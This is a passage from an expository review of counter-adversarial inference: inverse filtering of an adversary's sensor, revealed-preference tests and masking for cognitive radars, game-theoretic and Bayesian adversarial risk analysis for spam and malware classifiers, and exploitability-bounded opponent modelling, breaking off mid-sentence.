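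Learning can be slower still with two linked filters, which Krishnamurthy (2020) describes in *Adversarial Radar Inference*, a book chapter with the same short title as the joint paper. The first filter measures a fixed position. The second learns about the position only from a noisy view of the first one's estimates, then passes its own estimate back. The variance falls in proportion to *k* to the power −1/3, where *k* is the number of observations, so the second filter needs 1,000 times as many observations to cut it to a tenth. An ordinary Kalman filter needs ten times as many. This result comes from a case in which the second filter is also trying to find the position, although the chapter presents it as a general feature of inverse filtering. It does not apply to a drone that knows its own position.

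### Measuring the adversary's sensor

So far the defender has known how good the adversary's sensor is, but it may have to estimate this. Krishnamurthy and Rangaswamy model the sensor's reading as *C* times the true state plus noise, so a larger *C* means a clearer signal. The defender runs an inverse filter with each of many values of *C* and keeps the value that makes the adversary's observed actions most likely.

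The researchers compared this with estimating *C* from the adversary's own readings, which a defender would not normally have. They calculated the Cramér–Rao bound, which is the lowest variance that any unbiased estimate can achieve, for simulations of 1,000 steps. Taking square roots gives the smallest typical error:

| True *C* | Error using the adversary's readings | Error using its actions |
|---|---|---|
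| 0.5 | 0.015 | 0.073 |
| 1.5 | 0.035 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 0.046 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 0.068 | 0.58 |

A defender watching only actions would need roughly 22 times as much data to match the other method when *C* is 0.5, and 73 times as much when *C* is 3. This is probably because an adversary with a good sensor follows the defender closely whatever the exact value, so its actions look much the same at 3 as at 4. A computer search for the most likely value also takes longer, because nearby values are almost as likely. With enough data, the estimate still converges on the true value, provided the system is stable and different values of *C* lead to different behaviour.

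### Choosing movements that reveal the sensor

A defender can choose movements that provoke informative actions instead of waiting for them. Engineers call this optimal probing. Krishnamurthy and Rangaswamy show how to compare two patterns of movement without simulating either. They assume that the adversary acts more strongly when it believes the defender is in a more threatening state, and they measure a pattern by its signal-to-noise ratio, the average squared size of the adversary's action divided by the noise variance.

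In one example, the defender has two states, which could be "calm" and "threatening". Under the quieter pattern, a calm defender becomes threatening with probability 0.2, and a threatening one stays threatening with probability 0.3. Under the bolder pattern, the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.9. The defender is therefore threatening about 22 per cent of the time under the quieter pattern and 89 per cent under the bolder one. The bolder pattern has the higher signal-to-noise ratio.

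This ratio is a poor guide at the extreme, though. A defender that was always threatening would provoke the strongest possible actions. But the model assumes that the adversary knows the pattern of movement, so it would ignore its sensor and respond the same way every time. The defender would see that response clearly but learn nothing about the sensor.

The paper's numerical method avoids this by directly minimising the variance of the sensor estimate. It changes all the movement probabilities slightly in a random direction and then in the opposite one, simulates the whole exchange each time, and moves towards whichever gave the lower variance. Each round needs only two batches of simulations, however many probabilities there are. The search may settle on a pattern that is only locally best, though. The simulations need a value for the sensor's quality, so a defender would have to start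 with a guess and improve it as results came in.

Probing also risks alerting the adversary. In one pattern in the paper, the defender stops probing at a random time to stay hard to detect. The longer the probing continues on average, the higher the signal-to-noise ratio.

### What the defender has to know in advance

The original model assumes that the adversary knows *P*, the probabilities that govern the defender's movements. A real adversary would have to estimate *P* from the movements it had seen, and the defender would then have to infer the adversary's estimate. The model also assumes that the adversary does not react to probing. An adversary that does react can act in ways that confuse the defender. The two sides are then playing a game, which the paper leaves for later work.

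The defender also has to know how the adversary's beliefs lead to its actions. In the worked example, the adversary aimed at its own estimate. If it instead aims one unit ahead to allow for movement, an aim of 9 implies an estimate of 8, and the defender should settle on 8 instead of 8.5. A defender that has never seen the aiming rule could easily make the mistake of assuming that the adversary aims at its estimate. Some systems also reveal very little. A defender can detect a radar's transmissions, but a truck crew watching a camera drone can see only where it flies.

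Some later methods need less knowledge. Mattila, Rojas and colleagues (2020), in *Inverse Filtering for Hidden Markov Models with Applications to Counter-Adversarial Autonomous Systems*, allow for the adversary having wrong estimates of the defender's movements and its own sensor. They first assume the defender can see the adversary's beliefs directly. Checking every possible sequence of sensor readings would take too long, so they rearrange the filter's equation to put all the unknowns into one vector, which they recover efficiently with convex optimisation.

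They also prove when the answer is unique. If the defender has three possible states, four suitable beliefs and their updates for each possible sensor reading are enough to determine it, as long as no state or reading behaves like a mixture of the others. They extend the method to a defender that sees only noisy actions, and show that the defender can estimate the adversary's true sensor even if the adversary's filter uses the wrong settings.

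Mattila and colleagues still require a fixed number of states. *Inverse Stochastic Filtering for Inverse Cognition in counter-adversarial systems* (Singh, 2025), a doctoral thesis at the Indian Institute of Technology Delhi, extends inverse filtering to nonlinear movements and sensors and to noise that does not follow a bell curve. Some of its filters replace a curve with a straight line near the current estimate, and others pass a few chosen points through the exact equations. The most general is a particle filter, and Singh proves that it converges on the ideal inverse filter under mild conditions. The thesis also covers a defender whose manoeuvres are unknown to the adversary.

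Singh also relaxes the need for a known model. Some of the filters learn how the system behaves while estimating its state, so a defender can use them without knowing which filter the adversary runs. In simulations, inverse filters were reasonably accurate even when they were designed for the wrong adversary filter. Assuming a more sophisticated filter than the adversary's sometimes made them more accurate, though it took more computing. But Singh still assumes that the adversary does not know the defender is watching and does not try to hide what it does, which is the assumption that matters most against a capable opponent.

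### Testing whether a radar is maximising something

Even a perfect inverse filter would not reveal what the adversary's owners want. In machine learning, estimating a decision-maker's aims from its choices is called inverse reinforcement learning, and most methods for it assume that the decision-maker maximises some utility. Revealed-preference theory, which economists developed to study shoppers, tests that assumption first.

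The main result is Afriat's theorem, which the economist Sydney Afriat published in 1967. It provides a test of whether a shopper with consistent tastes and a fixed budget could have made a given list of purchases at given prices. Krishnamurthy and colleagues apply it to a cognitive radar, a radar that adapts its beam or signal to the situation. The radar divides its beam time among several drones that the defender controls. A drone's "price" is how precisely the radar can predict its position. The defender can raise the price by making the drone fly smoothly or lower it by making the drone fly erratically. Detectors on the drones measure how much beam time the radar "buys" on each.

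Suppose there are two drones and the radar's budget is 150 (the numbers are invented). In round 1 the prices are 1 and 2, and the radar gives the drones 100 and 25 units of beam time. In round 2 the prices are 2 and 1, and it gives them 25 and 100. Each allocation costs 150 in its own round but would have cost 225 in the other. The radar could not have chosen either allocation in the other round, so its choices are consistent.

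Now suppose that the radar chose 30 and 60 in round 1, and 60 and 30 in round 2. Each allocation still uses 150 of the radar's budget in the round when the radar chose it, but would have used only 120 in the other round. In round 1, the radar chose the first allocation even though the second would have used less of its budget, which shows that it preferred the first. In round 2 it showed the opposite preference. No fixed utility that increases with beam time can explain both choices.

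Afriat's theorem extends this to any number of rounds. The data are consistent with a utility if there are numbers *u* and positive numbers λ that satisfy the following inequality for every pair of rounds *s* and *t*:

*u*ₛ − *u*ₜ ≤ λₜ × (cost of allocation *s* at round *t*'s prices − cost of allocation *t* at those prices)

Here *u*ₜ is the utility of the allocation in round *t*, and λₜ is roughly the value of a little more budget in that round. In the consistent case, setting both λs to 1 lets *u*₂ − *u*₁ be anything from −75 to 75. In the inconsistent case, *u*₂ − *u*₁ must be at most −30λ₁ and *u*₁ − *u*₂ at most −30λ₂. Adding the two inequalities gives zero on the left and a negative number on the right, so there is no solution.

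Each solution also gives a complete utility function that fits the data, so the result is a set of possible utility functions rather than a single estimate. In the consistent case, the defender learns that 50 units for each drone gives the radar no more utility than either of its actual choices, because that split was available both times. The defender does not learn which of those two choices gives the radar more utility.

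Passing the test is fairly weak evidence that the radar is optimising. A simple radar that always gave each drone 50 units would pass, because its choices fit a preference for equal treatment. The defender also has to vary which drone uses the least budget per unit. If every drone used less per unit from one round to the next, a radar that used its whole budget could never fail. The test assumes that this budget is the radar's real limit, so a radar limited by time instead might fail while pursuing its aims consistently.

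Noise could make a radar that is maximising a utility look as if it isn't. To allow for this, the observer can calculate the smallest adjustment that would make the data pass the test, and conclude that the radar isn't maximising a utility only if noise would rarely require so large an adjustment. This keeps the chance of wrongly reaching that conclusion below a limit that the observer sets.

### Masking the radar's aims

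The radar's owners may realise that the drones' manoeuvres are a test. They are then the defender, and want to hide the radar's utility from the adversary flying the drones. Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry (2021), in *How Can a Cognitive Radar Mask Its Cognition?*, proposed that the radar should deliberately choose slightly sub-optimal actions, so that its true utility only just passes Afriat's test. An observer who trusts the utilities that pass by the widest margin would then overlook the true one.

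To see what this costs, suppose that the radar in the earlier example gains utility equal to the square root of each drone's beam time, added together. Its best choices are then the ones it made in the consistent case. The table shows two ways of moving towards an equal split, with the figures reversed in round 2:

| Beam time in round 1 | Utility | Loss | Excess cost of the other round's allocation |
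|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 25 | 15.00 | None | 75 |
| 75 and 37.5 | 14.78 | 1.4% | 37.5 |
| 50 and 50 | 14.14 | 5.7% | 0 |

The last column is a simple version of the margin by which the true utility passes. Halving this margin reduces the radar's utility by only 1.4 per cent, while removing it reduces utility by four times as much. Small deviations sacrifice little utility here because utility changes very little near its peak, whereas the margin shrinks steadily from the start.

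Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry (2022), in *How can a Radar Mask its Cognition?*, turn this into an optimisation. The radar chooses the responses that lose the least utility while reducing the margin by a chosen fraction, η, which ranges from 0 (hiding nothing) to 1 (removing the margin), though one passage in the paper reverses these. They simulated 50 rounds with four-part responses, for radars that adapted their signal and radars that divided their beam. In both cases the loss grew with η. They describe the loss as small but plot it without giving percentages. It also depended heavily on the utility function. For the same η, a radar whose utility was a sum of squares needed about a tenth of the deviation of one whose utility was a sum of square roots.

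When the observer's measurements are noisy, the radar instead tries to raise the chance that the observer wrongly concludes the radar has no utility to maximise. The simulations again showed a trade-off between confusing the observer and performing well. The radar had to deviate further to fool an observer that was more reluctant to conclude it had no utility. When the radar optimised only for hiding, it gave the same response in every round.

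That result points to a weakness in how the researchers measure success. They show that the true utility becomes harder to identify, but not that the adversary becomes worse at jamming the radar. A radar that always gives 50 units to each drone hides its utility but makes its next move very easy to predict. Masking therefore helps most if the radar can stop masking when it matters, or if the adversary needs the utility to predict behaviour in conditions it has not yet tested.

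A radar can hide its budget in a similar way. *Inverse-Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry, 2022) considers an adversary that already knows the utility and wants to find the budget. The radar misleads it by slightly breaking that budget. In a simulation of 100 rounds, the radar had to break the budget by more to hide it better. The paper also gives an upper bound on the probability that masking fails when the radar's measurements of the adversary's probes are noisy. With the other terms held fixed, the bound falls as the number of rounds grows, but it approaches 100 per cent as the noise disappears, so it guarantees little when the radar's measurements are accurate.

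All three masking papers assume that the adversary does not know about the masking. If the adversary suspected masking, it could stop favouring the utilities that pass by the widest margin and look among those that barely pass or narrowly fail. The radar would then have to allow for that search when choosing how to deviate. The researchers suggest modelling this as a game in which the adversary commits to its probes first, but they do not solve the game.

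## Forecasting the adversary's choice: equilibrium and Bayesian models

Inverse filtering estimates the current beliefs of an adversary's algorithm. To choose a countermeasure, a defender must also forecast the adversary's response, usually before seeing any. Much of the research on such forecasts concerns spam filters, where the filter's owner is the defender and the spammer is the adversary. Some researchers look for an equilibrium, assuming that each side knows what the other wants. Others estimate the probability of each action the adversary might take.

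### Treating classification as a game

In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues pointed out that spammers and fraudsters change their data in response to the programs used to detect them. Most learning programs are built on the assumption that nobody does this. The paper describes classification as a game and presents a filter that is optimal when the adversary plays its own optimal strategy. In the paper's spam tests, this filter could greatly outperform one trained in the ordinary way.

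Finding a Nash equilibrium of the full game was too hard, so they used a shorter procedure, which Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2018) describe in their own *Adversarial classification*:

1. The owner trains the best filter for mail that nobody has tampered with.
2. The spammer finds the best way to alter its messages against that filter.
3. The owner trains the best filter against those alterations, and the two sides can go on taking turns.

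For this to work, the spammer has to know how the filter scores every word, and the filter's owner has to know what each alteration costs the spammer and what a delivered message is worth to the spammer. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, called perfect knowledge of the filter unrealistic and studied an adversary that must learn how the filter behaves by sending it messages.

### Committing to a model first

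In 2011 Brückner and Scheffer proposed Stackelberg prediction games, in which the defender moves first by choosing the parameters of a predictive model. The adversary sees the model, then chooses how to transform the data. Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Machine Learning: Perspectives from Adversarial Risk Analysis*, explain that these games require the adversary to know the model completely and the defender to know the adversary's costs and all its possible moves. The defender can then predict the adversary's move without seeing it.

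If *d* is the defender's model, *a* is the adversary's transformation, and *C*_D and *C*_A are their costs, the defender solves:

Choose *d* to minimise *C*_D(*d*, *a*\*(*d*)), where *a*\*(*d*) is the *a* that minimises *C*_A(*d*, *a*)

This is a nested optimisation, because the defender must solve the adversary's problem for each model before evaluating that model. The defender's result can also change abruptly when the adversary's best response changes. In the earlier camouflage example, if the defender uses camouflage slightly more than one time in ten, instead of slightly less, the adversary retrains and the defender's average falls from almost 67.5 to about 52.5. Brückner and Scheffer avoided much of the difficulty by considering only simple cases in which a formula gives the solution.

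Adversarial training, a defence in which a model's owners train it on deceptive examples, is also a nested problem. The inner step searches for the small change to each input that most increases the model's error, and the outer step adjusts the model to reduce that error. This assumes that the adversary gains exactly what the defender loses, so the defender doesn't need to estimate the adversary's costs. However, the defender may spend effort on attacks no real adversary would find worthwhile.

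Brückner and colleagues later studied Nash prediction games, in which both sides choose at the same time, and found conditions under which there is exactly one equilibrium in which neither side randomises. Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016) allowed classifiers of any form in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* and found that the defender usually has to randomise.

### Why randomising can help

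An invented example shows why. A fraudster can take €2,000, €4,000 or €6,000 from a bank, and keeps the money even if the bank's classifier flags the withdrawal. Being flagged costs the fraudster €10,000 in lost opportunities and saves the bank the same amount in later thefts. There are four honest customers for every fraudster. Of the honest customers, 70% withdraw €2,000, 20% withdraw €4,000 and 10% withdraw €6,000. Flagging one of them costs the bank €10,000.

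If the bank always flags withdrawals of 6, the fraudster takes 4. The bank should then flag 4 instead, but if it does, the fraudster goes back to 6. No fixed rule is stable. The table shows the bank's loss per fraudster if the fraudster knows the rule and responds to it:

| Rule | Fraudster takes | Loss to fraud | Cost of false alarms | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nothing | 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
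| Always flag 6 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Always flag 4 and 6 | 2 | 2 | 12 | 14 |
| Flag 6 one time in five | 4 or 6 | 4 | 0.8 | 4.8 |

Under the last rule, taking 6 is worth 6 − 0.2 × 10 = 4 to the fraudster, the same as taking 4 with no risk. In equilibrium the fraudster takes 6 two times in five and 4 otherwise, so the bank gains nothing by flagging more or fewer withdrawals. Randomising reduces the bank's loss to 4.8, from 6 under the best fixed rule.

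Dritsoula and colleagues prove that the defender loses nothing by randomizing only among threshold rules, which flag every attack worth more than a certain amount to the adversary. This makes the game much easier to solve, because with 20 possible attacks there are more than a million classifiers but only 21 threshold rules. They also find that the adversary should mostly copy the habits of honest users, but only within the range of the most profitable attacks.

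These results depend on the adversary keeping its reward when it is caught. That assumption is reasonable for a malicious phone app that has already collected data by the time the app store removes it, but not for spam, because a blocked message earns nothing. Dritsoula and colleagues also assume that both sides know all the payoffs.

A defender can also randomise which learning algorithm it uses. Farchi, Shehory and Barash (2019), in *Defending via strategic ML selection*, consider data with groups of attributes that carry much the same information. The defender trains on one attribute from each group, and the adversary corrupts one from each group without knowing the defender's choices. The defender loses a point for each attribute that both sides picked.

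With two groups of two attributes each, a defender that always uses the same pair loses 2 points once the adversary identifies the pair. If both sides choose at random, the average loss is ½ + ½ = 1, and neither side can improve on this by changing its strategy alone. In general, the average loss is the sum of 1/*n* over the groups, where *n* is the number of attributes in a group, so randomising helps more when the defender has more substitutes.

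The substitutes have to be nearly as good as each other. Farchi and colleagues tested this on 1,000 small pictures of clothing, using 800 to train a classifier and 200 to test it. With all 784 pixels, its accuracy was 0.786. When they divided the pixels into 250 to 300 groups and used one random pixel from each, accuracy was about 0.77. This supports the assumption about substitutes, but they did not test the defence against an attack. If some algorithms are better than others, the defender should use the better ones more often, and the adversary can then concentrate on those.

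### The common-knowledge objection

The equilibrium of the fraud example is easy to compute because both sides know every number in it. Game theorists call this common knowledge, meaning that each side knows the other's aims and beliefs, knows that the other knows its own, and so on. Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, object that adversaries in security problems try to hide this information. They add that equilibrium solutions are often sensitive to errors in it, and that a game may have several equilibria with no clear way to choose between them. They consider none of these criticisms decisive.

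John Harsanyi had already relaxed the assumption in 1967, when he proposed games in which each player has a private "type" that determines its aims and beliefs. An air force might not know whether its enemy is the type that can retrain a classifier with little effort. But Harsanyi's solution still requires both sides to agree on how likely each type is, and to know that they agree. An enemy that hides how much effort retraining takes is unlikely to reveal what it thinks others believe about that effort.

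### Adversarial risk analysis

Adversarial risk analysis (ARA) drops the requirement that the two sides agree. It advises only the defender, using the defender's own beliefs. David Rios Insua, Jesus Rios and David Banks introduced it in 2009, building on earlier proposals by Bayesian statisticians to treat an opponent's move like any other uncertain event. Those proposals didn't say where the probabilities should come from. ARA derives them from a model of the adversary's own decision:

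1. The defender writes down the adversary's options and the expected utility of each one, as the adversary would calculate it.
2. The defender puts a probability distribution on every part of that calculation it doesn't know, such as the adversary's costs and beliefs.
3. A program draws one value from each distribution and finds the adversary's best option for those values.
4. The program repeats this many times. The share of draws in which an option comes out best is the forecast probability of that option.
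5. The defender calculates the expected utility of each countermeasure using these forecasts, and picks the highest.

If *K* is the number of draws, the forecast for an adversary's action *a* in response to a countermeasure *d* is:

*p*(*a* | *d*) ≈ (number of draws in which *a* is best against *d*) / *K*

In the camouflage example, suppose the defender thinks that retraining could take 5 to 20 points off the adversary's score, with every value equally likely, and that adding sensors takes off 30, as before. Against decoys, the adversary scores 35 if it keeps its classifier and 45 minus the deduction if it retrains. It therefore retrains whenever the deduction is below 10, which happens in about a third of the draws. The expected utility of decoys is ⅔ × 65 + ⅓ × 55 = 61.7. Against camouflage, the adversary retrains in every draw, so camouflage scores 30. Restricted movement still scores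 50, so the defender chooses decoys.

The adversary in this model never makes a mistake, so the forecast is spread over two options only because the defender doesn't know the cost. In quantal response, it is spread because the adversary sometimes chooses badly. A defender can combine the two approaches. Banks and colleagues distinguish uncertainty about the adversary's aims, beliefs and resources from uncertainty about how it makes decisions. They suggest, for example, giving a probability of one third each to an adversary that seeks an equilibrium, one that doesn't think strategically, and one that responds to a non-strategic defender.

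When the adversary sees the countermeasure before it acts, as in this example, ARA and Harsanyi's method lead to the same choice if they use the same probabilities. Each draw in ARA corresponds to one of Harsanyi's types. Unlike Harsanyi's method, ARA gives the defender a way to construct the types and doesn't require the adversary to agree with the result. When both sides act at once, the two methods can lead to different choices, because the adversary's decision then also depends on what it expects the defender to do.

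### The classification rule

Naveiro and colleagues applied ARA to a filter that receives a message *x*′ and has to decide whether it is spam (+) or honest mail (−). The spammer may have altered the message, so the filter considers every original message *x* that the spammer could have turned into *x*′. It chooses the label *y* that maximises:

*u*(*y*, +) × *p*(+) × Σₓ *p*(*x* → *x*′ | *x*, +) × *p*(*x* | +) + *u*(*y*, −) × *p*(−) × *p*(*x*′ | −)

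The terms are:

- *u*(*y*, +) and *u*(*y*, −) are the owner's utilities for choosing label *y* when the message is really spam or really honest.
- *p*(+) and *p*(−) are the shares of spam and honest mail.
- *p*(*x* | +) is the probability that a piece of spam started out as *x*, before any tampering.
- *p*(*x* → *x*′ | *x*, +) is the probability that a spammer with message *x* would turn it into *x*′. This is the forecast from ARA.
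- *p*(*x*′ | −) is the probability that an honest message looks like *x*′. It needs no forecast, because the model assumes that nobody tampers with honest mail.

The owner can estimate everything except the forecast from past mail, provided that nobody has tampered with it.

For example, suppose 40% of mail is spam (the numbers are invented). Before tampering, 70% of spam contains "prize" but not "meeting", and 5% contains both words. Among legitimate messages, 2% contain "prize" but not "meeting", and 8% contain both. The spammer can add "meeting" to a message to make it look legitimate.

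To forecast this, the owner assumes that the spammer values a delivered message at 5 and a blocked one at −5, and that adding a word reduces the spammer's payoff by between 0.4 and 0.6. The owner also thinks the spammer expects a 90% chance of being blocked without "meeting", and some chance *P* between 50% and 100% with it. Adding the word benefits the spammer when 10 × (0.9 − *P*) is greater than the reduction. This is true in about 70% of random draws from these ranges, so the forecast is 0.7.

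A message arrives with both words. The spam side of the rule has a weight of 0.4 × (0.05 + 0.7 × 0.7) = 0.216, and the honest side has a weight of 0.6 × 0.08 = 0.048. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the filter should block the message. A filter that ignored tampering would give spam a weight of only 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02 and deliver the message.

Blocking honest mail is usually worse than delivering spam. In one experimental setting, a correct decision scores 1, delivering spam scores −1 and blocking honest mail scores −10. The filter should then block a message only if the weight for spam is more than 5.5 times the weight for honest mail, which is a threshold of 0.264 in this example. The weight for spam is 0.216, so the filter delivers the message.

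If the owner replaces the range for *P* with its average, 75%, and treats that as common knowledge, adding the word is always the spammer's better choice. The forecast then rises to 1 and the weight for spam to 0.3, so the filter blocks the message. But the filter also assigns zero probability to spam that contains "prize" alone, so a spammer who forgets to add "meeting" will get every such message through.

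### Where to stop modelling each other

The hardest part of the forecast is *P*, the spammer's estimate of its chance of being blocked, because it depends on what the spammer thinks the owner expects it to do. The owner therefore has to model the spammer's model of the owner, which contains a model of the spammer, and so on.

More levels of reasoning do not always give a better answer. In the version of the example where blocking honest mail scores −10, an owner who expects no tampering blocks messages with "prize" alone and delivers those with both "prize" and "meeting". A spammer who anticipates this adds "meeting". An owner who expects every spammer to do so blocks messages with both words and delivers those with "prize" alone. A spammer who anticipates that leaves the messages unchanged, and the best filter is then the first one again. The owner's decision therefore depends on whether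 the reasoning stops after an odd or an even number of steps.

Analysts who use ARA can stop adding levels of reasoning when they run out of information. At that level, they give the unknown quantities a non-informative distribution, which favours no value in particular. Another option is to stop at the level where people usually stop. Experiments by Stahl and Wilson in the 1990s suggest that people rarely go beyond level 2, except in highly structured games such as chess. A level-2 thinker assumes that the opponent is responding to someone who doesn't think strategically. Each level also gives the analyst more to estimate. In Banks and colleagues' account, the analyst needs five sets of utilities or probabilities for a level-1 analysis and seven for a level-2 analysis.

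Naveiro and colleagues stop early by assuming that the spammer's estimate of the chance of being blocked is centred on the owner's probability that such a message is spam. They represent this estimate with a beta distribution, a bell-like curve between 0 and 1, whose width the owner can adjust to reflect how well it knows the spammer. This is convenient, but it builds in a mild form of mirror-imaging, because it assumes that the spammer sees the filter roughly as its owner does.

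### The spam experiment

Naveiro and colleagues tested the rule on a public collection of 4,601 emails, 1,813 of them spam. They recorded only whether each email contained each of 54 words. The spammer could add at most one word to a message. The researchers compared their classifier with naive Bayes, a standard filter of the time that treats each word as separate evidence. They repeated the test 100 times, each with a different split of the emails into training and test sets.

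The attack cut the accuracy of naive Bayes from 0.886 to 0.761. The share of spam it missed rose from 19% to 50%. The ARA classifier reached 0.919 on the attacked mail, which was better than naive Bayes had managed on mail that nobody had altered. In a later test with up to two added words and two more collections of email, the researchers used a faster version that considered only a sample of the possible originals:

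| Emails | Words added | Naive Bayes under attack | ARA classifier under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original collection | At most 1 | 0.761 | 0.919 |
| Original collection | At most 2 | 0.724 | 0.904 |
| Enron-Spam | At most 2 | 0.534 | 0.824 |
| Ling-Spam | At most 2 | 0.800 | 0.958 |

Under attack, the naive Bayes filter missed all the spam in the Enron and Ling-Spam collections. Its accuracy of 0.8 on Ling-Spam came entirely from legitimate mail it classified correctly, so accuracy alone understates the failure.

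Much of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. The simulated spammer could add words so easily that it hardly ever left a message unchanged. A message that looked like unaltered spam was therefore probably honest, just as "prize" alone was in the example. This advantage depends on spammers continuing to tamper, because if they stopped, the classifier would too readily accept unaltered spam as honest.

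The simulated spammer in the main test was a strong opponent because it knew the true chance of being blocked, but the test also favoured ARA because the spammer's gains and costs were exactly the averages of the owner's distributions. The researchers therefore ran a second test in which the spammer's estimate of its chance of being blocked differed from the owner's assumption. They compared the ARA classifier with an equilibrium solution that treated the assumed estimate as common knowledge.

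When the spammer's estimate was close to the assumed value, the equilibrium solution did about as well as an ARA classifier with a narrow distribution and better than one with a wide distribution, which allowed for uncertainty that wasn't there. As the estimate moved further away, the equilibrium solution lost accuracy and did worse than ARA. The ARA classifier's accuracy stayed above 0.89 when the errors followed the kind of distribution it assumed, and above 0.87 when they followed a different one.

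This is good evidence that ARA can tolerate errors in one number, the spammer's estimate of its chance of being blocked, which the researchers chose because it is the hardest to assess. But the spammer in these tests still had the goals the owner assumed and still attacked by adding words, so the results provide little evidence about how ARA would handle an adversary that misspells "prize" or sends its message as a picture.

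### Malware and neural networks

The original rule works only with classifiers that model how messages of each kind are distributed. In *Protecting Classifiers From Attacks*, Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues (2020) extended it to other classifiers. Their program generates possible original items, simulates what the adversary would do to each, and keeps the originals whose altered versions resemble the item that arrived. It then averages the classifier's predictions for those originals.

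They tested this on software described by 76 features, which was either harmless or one of three kinds of malware. The unprotected classifier had an accuracy of 0.68 on untouched files and 0.52 when the adversary could change one feature. The ARA version reached 0.66 under the same attack. The researchers also tried a simpler defence, which treated every file within one change of the observed one as an equally likely original. It scored 0.52, the same as the unprotected classifier. The improvement therefore came from modelling which changes the adversary would want to make, rather than from allowing for tampering in general.

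This approach is too slow for images, which have far more features. For neural networks, Gallego and colleagues move the computation to training. They train the network on simulated attacks, as in adversarial training, but randomly vary the strength and length of the attacks to reflect uncertainty about the adversary. In tests on handwritten digits, a small network trained this way resisted two standard attacks better than one trained with ordinary adversarial training.

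### The cost of simulating an adversary

To classify one message, the basic program needs about *K* × *N* × *G* units of computing, where *K* is the number of draws, *N* is the number of possible originals and *G* is the computing needed to solve the spammer's problem once. If the spammer can add only one word, a message containing ten of the 54 words could have come from 11 originals: the message itself or one of the ten versions with one of those words removed. With 1,000 draws, the program simulates 11,000 decisions. If the spammer can add or remove any words, there are 2⁵⁴ possible originals, or about 18 quadrillion.

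Naveiro and colleagues reduced the computation by considering only a random sample of the originals. Using half of them typically doubled the speed and lowered accuracy only from 0.919 to 0.905, while using a tenth lowered it to 0.841. A 16-core processor made a version of the program almost five times faster.

The problem grows just as quickly when the defender also has many options. El-Amine (2021), in *Computational Efficiency in Multivariate Adversarial Risk Analysis Models*, simulated two commanders dividing their forces among battlefields, with the second commander seeing the first one's choice. An exact solution takes just over a million calculations for two battlefields and about 10 quadrillion for five. Even with formulas replacing the slowest steps, solving for five battlefields took 43 days. El-Amine's sampling method, which concentrates on the most promising options, found the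 same best choice in 44 hours. For three battlefields, the sampling method was slower, taking 24 minutes compared with nine for the formulas.

Many applications have therefore been small or have given the adversary few options. Analysts have used ARA to plan convoy routes past roadside bombs, protect ships from Somali pirates and choose security measures for a railway troubled by pickpockets and fare evaders. In the railway case, the client could choose from many measures, but the modeled adversary only decided whether to steal.

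In *Bayesian Graphs of Intelligent Causation*, Ramiah, Smith and colleagues (2024) try to reduce what the defender has to guess. Two of them work at Dstl, the British government's defence laboratory. They combine ARA with causal graphs, diagrams of what affects what, and apply the result to an enemy trying to get an agent into a friendly country. Ordinary causal models assume that nobody changes their plans in response to a measure such as stricter border checks. Ramiah and colleagues add the enemy's intentions, capabilities and knowledge to the graph so that it can represent such a response. If both sides understand the basic process in the same way, the defender needs to forecast only the steps that the enemy would change. This saves a lot of work, but the defender has to assume that the enemy shares that understanding.

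### When the defender's probabilities are wrong

Banks and colleagues name Harsanyi and Roger Myerson among the game theorists who have criticised the Bayesian approach to games. One objection to ARA is that a defender's subjective probabilities can be badly wrong. In the camouflage example, suppose the defender is sure that retraining would cost the adversary more than 60 points and extra sensors more than 70. ARA will then forecast a fixed classifier in every draw, and the defender will choose camouflage even if the true costs are 15 and 30 and the adversary is certain to retrain. More draws won't reveal the mistake, because they all come from the same wrong distributions.

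Banks and colleagues note that if the forecast gives every adversary action some probability, ARA will never choose a countermeasure when another does at least as well against every action and better against at least one. This rules out only plainly bad choices. It would not rule out camouflage, which is the best option against a fixed classifier.

Past behaviour can correct a forecast if the defender has seen enough of it. A simple method gives each action *i* a starting weight αᵢ and adds the number of times *n*ᵢ that the adversary has taken it:

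*p*(*i*) = (αᵢ + *n*ᵢ) / Σⱼ (αⱼ + *n*ⱼ)

A defender who expects the adversary to retrain against decoys a third of the time can give retraining a weight of 1 and keeping the classifier a weight of 2. If the adversary then retrains on three of the next four occasions, the forecast rises to (1 + 3) / (3 + 4), or 57%. With starting weights of 10 and 20, it would rise only to 38%, because larger weights represent more confidence in the initial forecast and it takes more evidence to change it. The method assumes that the adversary's habits stay the same.

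The game theorists' reply is strongest when the two sides' interests are exactly opposed. Unlike a best response to a forecast, an equilibrium strategy then guarantees the defender a known minimum whatever the adversary believes or does. Once the adversary has costs of its own, the equilibrium also depends on guesses about those costs. In the earlier game, the defender's equilibrium mixture of camouflage and decoys averaged 60, but it would average only 38 against an adversary that could add sensors at no cost.

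## How far to rely on a model of the adversary

A defender with a forecast of the adversary's behaviour can either act on it fully, or ignore it and play an equilibrium strategy. Acting on it fully gains the most if the forecast is right, but may lose heavily if it is wrong. Much of the research on strategies between these extremes comes from games, especially poker, where researchers can measure the gain and the risk.

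### The trade-off in rock-paper-scissors

In rock-paper-scissors, suppose a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, and the defender expects the adversary to play rock 50% of the time, and paper and scissors 25% each. If the defender is right, always playing paper gains 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 a round on average. But if the adversary always plays scissors, the defender loses 1 every round. Choosing each move at random with equal probability averages zero against any adversary.

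The exploitability of a strategy is how much it can lose, relative to safe play, against the opponent best able to punish it. If *v* is the most the defender can guarantee on average and *u*(σ, τ) is its average payoff when it plays σ and the adversary plays τ, then:

Exploitability of σ = *v* − (lowest *u*(σ, τ) over all τ)

In rock-paper-scissors, playing each move with equal probability has an exploitability of 0, and always playing paper has an exploitability of 1. *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games* (McCracken and Bowling, 2004) calls a strategy ε-safe if its exploitability is at most ε. The defender chooses ε, then finds the ε-safe strategy that does best against its model of the adversary.

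Suppose the defender accepts a worst-case loss of 0.1 a round. It could play paper 10% of the time and play evenly otherwise, but this is not the best it can do:

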